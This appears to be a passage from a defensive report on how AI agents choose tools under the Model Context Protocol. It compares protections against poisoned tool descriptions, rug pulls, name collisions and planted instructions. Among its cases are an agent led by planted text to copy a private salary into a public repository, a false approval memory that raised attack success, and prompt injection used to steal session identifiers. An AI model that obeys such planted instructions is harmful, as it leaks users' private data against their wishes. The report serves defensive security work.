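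Most routing errors are much harder to notice. If the assistant deletes Thursday's meeting instead of declining the invitation, it will probably report that it has cancelled the meeting, and the user will believe it. The organizer, who never received a decline, then waits for someone who doesn't come, and is more likely to blame the user than the assistant's choice of tool. A customer whose billing question goes to a returns agent may get a polite but useless answer and either ask again or give up.

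The company that runs the system can easily miss the error too. Its logs may record which agent handled a request but not which one should have, so somebody has to read the conversation and judge. Success rates can also hide the problem, as they did in Anand and Chattaraj's decoy tests. An employee who spots a misrouted request is likely to reword a description without telling anyone outside the company.

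Security companies have good reason to look for attacks and publicise them. Invariant Labs, Koi Security, AppOmni and Forever Security all sell protection against the kinds of attack they reported. This doesn't make their findings wrong. Few people have a similar reason to publish an account of a misrouted billing question, and the company responsible may find it embarrassing.

Companies publish too little to show whether attacks or accidental errors cause more trouble, and outside researchers can't easily fill that gap. The AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluations, third-party tests or benchmark results for ServiceNow's agents. Salesforce presumably has data on how often its routers misdirect requests, but it has published only the threshold of seven subagents.

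## Checks on descriptions and limits on wrong calls

Somebody can check a tool at several points between its publication and a call to it. Each check compares different things, so each catches different failures.

| When | Check | What it compares | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Vetting by a registry | The publisher's claimed name with the account or domain behind it | A bad tool from a verified publisher |
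| Installation | Scan | The description with known signs of attack | False claims that sound ordinary |
| Installation | Generated description | The description with the code | Tools whose code nobody can inspect |
| Delivery | Signature | The text received with the text the publisher signed | False claims in the signed text |
| Each new tool list | Fingerprint | The current text with the approved text | A tool that was bad from the start |
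| Each new tool list | Duplicate-name check | Tool names across servers | Different names for the same job |
| Before a call | Call check | The call with the user's request or a fixed rule | A wrong call that fits both |

### Vetting by a registry

The official MCP Registry, which is still a preview, mainly checks who is publishing. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each server's name contains a GitHub account or web domain, and only the owner of that account or domain can publish under it. Someone who copied Postmark's email server could list the copy only under their own account or domain. This helps users who read the full name, but not those who search for "postmark" and take the first result. Someone who re-registered an abandoned GitHub account could presumably publish under its old name.

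The registry doesn't host or scan code. It leaves scanning to package registries such as npm and to marketplaces that reuse its listings. The software security company Socket quotes Antanavicius, who worked on the registry, as saying that the project had deferred measures against tool poisoning to a later version.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users of the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and servers whose descriptions are filled with marketing copy unrelated to what the code does. They don't remove servers that have bugs or security weaknesses, or that duplicate others. This policy probably blocks few honest publishers and places little burden on them, but it leaves most problems with descriptions uncorrected.

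For one package format, the publisher also has to list a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents. The registry doesn't check this fingerprint, but the Model Context Protocol project says that applications check it before installing the package. This catches a file that someone has swapped since publication. Four coding agents omitted a similar check in the Plugin4Shell case.

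The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organisations to choose maintained servers, apply their most stringent code review and list approved servers in an internal registry. Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* adds that developers should lock each package to a specific, verified version. Users who had locked `postmark-mcp` to one of its first 15 versions would have avoided the line that copied their emails. But reviewing every update takes skilled work, and an organisation that never updates misses security fixes.

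### Scanning the description

A scanner checks a tool's description for signs of an attack, such as instructions to read unrelated files, before the model reads it. The simple scanner in the cross-framework study caught 44% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. At those rates, most flagged tools would be harmless when poisoned tools are rare. If 10 of 10,000 tools were poisoned, the scanner would catch about 4 of them and flag about 720 harmless ones.

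A second language model can check a description's meaning as well as its wording, as SecCard does for agent cards. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, combined this kind of vetting with a check that the description hasn't changed and rules applied while the agent runs. They tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model with tools they had built for searching, email, calendars and files. Some of the poisoned descriptions differed from the legitimate ones only by a phrase that encouraged the use of personal information.

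Without the defence, up to 36% of trials led to an unsafe call. All three layers together reduced this to 15% and blocked 74% of attacks. The 36% is the highest baseline result, so the average improvement may be smaller than the drop from 36% to 15%. These results also don't show how many legitimate tools the defence would block. Vetting with a second model requires an extra model call for each description, though an application can reuse a saved verdict until the description changes.

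### Generating the description from the code

TrustDesc, the system that Ye and colleagues built, doesn't try to decide whether a publisher's description is honest. It discards the description and writes a new one from the tool's source code, in three steps:

1. **Find the relevant code.** A program traces which functions the tool can reach, and a model removes branches that it never uses. For example, the shared code behind one chart tool supports custom styles, but the tool never passes a style to it. From the untrimmed code, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly inferred that users could choose one.
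2. **Write the description.** Publishers could hide praise in the code, so the program first deletes all comments, cuts names to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them. A model then describes what the remaining code does and what inputs it needs.
3. **Test the claims.** An agent tries tasks that depend on each claim, and a judge model reads the records. In one case, the new description said that a spreadsheet tool added a missing equals sign to formulas. The tool returned an error instead, so the system corrected the description.

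Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original tool descriptions and 87.7% with generated ones, averaged across the four models that wrote them. Replacing the originals rarely did harm, since at most two tasks succeeded only with the originals, whichever model wrote the replacements. But half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have favoured them, and the agent ran only on Gemini 3 Flash.

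The system also removed the harmful instructions or misleading praise from all seven published poisoned descriptions in the test. The test was small, and it examined the new text without measuring how a model behaved after reading it.

A third test offered an agent a good tool and a deliberately worsened copy, both with generated descriptions. Random choice would pick the copy half the time. The agent chose the copy 41.6% of the time when the copy lacked security checks, 18.8% when it lacked one feature and about 14% when it lacked two. Agents reading generated descriptions evidently notice missing features much more easily than missing security checks.

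Ye and colleagues then had a model play an attacker who could change only the names of functions and variables. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the attacker's version between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. They conclude that the system resists such attacks, which seems somewhat generous because a real attacker could keep whichever version did best. However, the 67.4% may partly reflect chance.

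Gemini 3 Flash generated a description in 26 seconds for about 1.3 cents. GPT-5.2 took 97 seconds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 11 cents. The agent's running costs hardly changed afterwards. Generating descriptions costs little for a developer who installs a few dozen tools, but someone has to do it again whenever the code changes.

The bigger limitation is that TrustDesc needs the source code, which operators of remote servers often don't publish. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 servers for the experiment but had to drop eight because those servers were remote or required paid accounts. They also assume that the code isn't malicious and leave malware detection to other scanners. A faithful description of `postmark-mcp` might have mentioned the blind copies, but they didn't test cases like that.

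### Signed definitions

Publishers can sign agent cards under A2A, but MCP has no built-in way to sign tool definitions. *MCP-38* notes that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, and recommends signing the file that defines a server's tools. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), proposed in 2025, would add signing to MCP. The provider would sign each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions it needs, and the application would ask the user for approval again when a new version appears.

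As with agent cards, a signature on a tool description would show whether an intruder had altered the text, but not whether the publisher's own claims were false. Checking a signature takes almost no time. Deciding whose keys to trust and replacing keys safely are harder, and a mistake in either could make an application reject a legitimate tool.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, also favours signatures. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, OWASP's February 2026 guide for MCP developers recommends them against both tool poisoning and rug pulls. Signatures help against a rug pull only if somebody other than the publisher changed the text, or if a new version triggers a new approval, as in ETDI.

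### Fingerprints and renewed approval

Fingerprinting deals with changes no matter who makes them, and it needs no cooperation from the publisher. When the user approves a tool, the application computes

*h* = *H*(name, description, schema)

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that in practice changes whenever the text does. Each time the server sends its tool list, the application computes the code again. If the result differs from *h*, the application withholds the tool from the model until the user approves the new text. The schema has to be part of the fingerprint because it can contain instructions too.

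Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* offers free software called mcp-context-protector, which records a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates. It would have exposed the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not the changed code in `postmark-mcp`.

Checking tool descriptions for changes takes negligible computing, but users have to read the changes. The software alerts them to every legitimate correction, such as a note in `delete_event` that it is only for meetings the user organised. Showing just the altered words would make the changes easier to judge, but an approval screen protects users only if it shows everything the model reads.

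The NSA warns that servers can often change their abilities or access to data without new approval. Users may therefore never learn that a service they once judged harmless can now reach sensitive data.

### Duplicate names

An application can compare the tool names on all connected servers before passing them to the model. When two match, it can reject one of the tools or add a prefix to each name. Rejection stops a malicious server from taking over a trusted tool's name, and it accounted for Pydantic AI's lower attack rate in the cross-framework study. But rejection also blocks legitimate tools when two developers choose the same name, such as `search`, which prefixes avoid.

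An application can base the prefix on a label the user chose or an identifier of its own, but it shouldn't use the name a server reports for itself. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) warns applications not to rely on that name, because two servers can report the same one. A malicious server could call itself "calendar" and receive the same prefix as the real calendar server.

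### Checking the call before it runs

Software can check a call after the model writes it and stop it before it runs. The check can catch a bad call whether it came from a poisoned description, a planted email or a mistake by the model, because it examines what the agent is about to do.

Han describes three systems of this kind. CaMeL takes control of call order and data flow away from the model. Progent applies permission rules to tool names and arguments, and AgentSpec offers a small programming language for rules that apply while an agent runs. In the meeting example, a rule might allow `decline_invitation` to contact only the event's organiser. The call in the poisoned weather tool's example, which also sends the reply to an outside address, would then fail however convincing the description was.

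A rule can catch only the mistakes its author anticipated. "Cancel my meeting" fits both `delete_event` and `decline_invitation`, so comparing the call with the user's words wouldn't reveal the usual mistake, which is calling `delete_event` on an event someone else organised. A rule limiting `delete_event` to events the user organised would catch it, but somebody has to write that rule and the software has to look up the organiser. Strict rules also block legitimate requests, such as forwarding an invitation to a colleague. In spring 2026, the Model Context Protocol project was discussing a draft proposal for checks before a call.

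### The same defence on different models

A text-based defence works only if the model follows it, so its effect can vary between models. Han tested a warning label on a malicious tool that was described as reporting a computer's status but ran an attacker's commands. The label's instructions were to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the code wasn't available.

The label reduced the share of runs in which the model went along with the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%. When the attacker also planted a false memory that the user had already approved the tool, the share rose to 61.7%. Adding a statement that past records are unverified and don't authorise a call then reduced it to 4.4%. The label could override the false memory with a GLM model, but usually not with DeepSeek and MiniMax models.

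When a legitimate tool was available beside the malicious one, the label led agents to treat both as untrustworthy. When the task required the malicious tool, much less data reached the attacker, but data still leaked locally in 76.1% of runs. Taken literally, the label would also rule out most remote tools, since their code isn't available to inspect.

Singh and Mittal, also cited by Han, found that the same change to a prompt could protect one model and make another more vulnerable. They attribute most of the effect to the content of the added text, since neutral text of the same length had much less effect. A developer who switches models should therefore test such defences again. Fingerprints and permission limits depend less on the model because ordinary software enforces them.

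### Narrow permissions

Any of these checks can fail, so developers also need to limit what a wrong call can do. The most direct way is to give each agent and tool only the access its job requires. If the assistant could read the calendar and answer invitations but not delete events, choosing `delete_event` would produce an error and Priya's meeting would stay on the calendar.

The NSA uses GitHub's MCP server to illustrate the danger of broad access. The server's tools could receive permission to read and write in all of a user's repositories, public and private. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, an agent following planted instructions used this access to copy private data, including a salary, into a game's public repository. If the agent had had access to only that repository, it could have followed the same instructions without finding the salary.

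The July 2026 version of MCP makes such limits somewhat easier to apply. A server may now list only the tools the caller is permitted to use, so the model isn't shown the others. Requests sent over the web also carry the tool's name in a header, which a company's gateway can use to allow or block calls, according to the Model Context Protocol project. A gateway that reads only the name can block `delete_event` entirely, but it can't allow the call for meetings the user organised and block it for Priya's.

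Permissions tend to grow over time. OWASP ranks this "scope creep" second, just ahead of tool poisoning, in its beta list of ten MCP risks. Even narrow permissions can't prevent harm from actions the agent's job requires. An assistant that manages the user's own events must be able to delete them, and it may delete the wrong one.

### Keeping private data away from untrusted tools

Permissions that are reasonable on their own can be dangerous together. An agent that reads private files, reads text from strangers and sends messages can follow a stranger's instruction to send the files out. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out in a blog post on tool annotations that this risk comes from the whole session rather than any single server. A user can create it by connecting one more server.

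The post quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested labelling tools by these three abilities and never allowing all three in a session that has read untrusted text. The software could instead ask a person before any call that might send data out. It would only need to keep track of what the agent had read, not recognise an attack.

The rule would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, since almost every email assistant has all three abilities. It also depends on tools being labelled correctly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers describe their tools' behaviour in optional annotations, but a malicious server can supply false annotations as easily as a false description. According to the MCP project, a proposal for standard labels about trust and sensitive data was still a draft in spring 2026, so for now developers have to classify the tools themselves.

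The NSA recommends a coarser version that is simpler to run, in which organisations group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. A public weather tool, for example, would never share a zone with health records. For private data, the agency prefers a server on the organisation's own systems. It also advises sending outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only listed addresses. Such a filter could have stopped the calculator that sent private files to an outside server, but not the WhatsApp demonstration, because the stolen messages left through WhatsApp itself.

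### Confirmation before irreversible actions

Asking users to approve every tool call wears them out, and *MCP-38* lists this "consent fatigue" as a separate threat. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending a message or paying for something.

A useful confirmation question includes the fact the user needs to make the decision. For example, asking "Priya organised this meeting. Delete it from your calendar without telling her?" would probably prevent the mistake, while asking only "Run `delete_event`?" might not.

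Since July 2026, an MCP server has been able to send users questions like this without keeping a connection open. It pauses the call and returns a request for more information, and the application repeats the call with the user's answer. Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the Model Context Protocol announcement that this will let Supabase's tools ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

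A malicious server, though, may not ask for confirmation or may word its question misleadingly. The application therefore needs its own confirmation step that shows the full arguments of the call. Confirmation also fails if the harmful step looks safe, as it did in Invariant Labs' calculator demonstration.

### Logs of who chose what

Logs can show what happened in a wrong call and help people undo it, but they don't prevent it. The NSA recommends recording every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. It found that many MCP systems keep minimal records or none. The same gap is eighth on OWASP's list.

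Such a log would show that the assistant called `delete_event`, but not why. To investigate a wrong choice, a developer would also need the user's request, the available tools or agents, and the descriptions in use at the time. To save space, the log could store a fingerprint of each description, as long as the developer keeps a copy of every version. The developer could then distinguish a search error, in which `decline_invitation` never reached the model, from a choice error. The log would contain private messages and meeting details, so it would need the same protection as the original data.

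### What MCP requires since July 2026

The MCP specification separates requirements for developers from recommendations. In the revision of 28 July 2026, most of the requirements for tools apply to servers. Most of the measures that protect a user from a bad server are only recommendations for applications.

| | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs, and keep the tool list the same across connections | Use a unique name for each of its tools, list them in a consistent order, and notify subscribed applications of changes |
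| Application | Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Show which tools the model has, ask before sensitive operations, show a call's inputs, check results before the model reads them, distinguish tools with the same name, and log calls |

The rule about connections is new, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that follows it must show the same tool list to a reviewer and a user who have the same permissions at any given moment. But the list may still change over time, and a malicious server can ignore the rule.

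The rules for tools don't require an application to fingerprint descriptions, verify a publisher's signature or ask again after a change. Applications that connect over the web must reject tool definitions with invalid header settings, but this requirement doesn't cover misleading text. The specification recommends but doesn't require a consistent order of tools, although order strongly affects which tool some models choose.

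The revision also removed sessions, which had let a server keep information about a client between requests. A server that needs to keep information, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this moves the burden of security from the protocol to developers, because an attacker could use prompt injection to plant or read such an identifier.

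The danger of a stolen identifier depends on whether the server has logins. The specification's non-binding guidance recommends that servers with logins check on every call whether the caller may use the identifier. If they do, a stolen identifier is of little use to someone without the right account. A server without logins can't make that check, so anyone who has the identifier can use it. The guidance recommends that such servers make identifiers hard to guess and let them expire.

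The NSA published its advice two months before the revision, so its warnings about stolen session IDs are partly out of date. Its main complaint, that MCP's security depends on how carefully each developer implements it, still applies. Two applications can follow every binding rule and still give their users very different protection.
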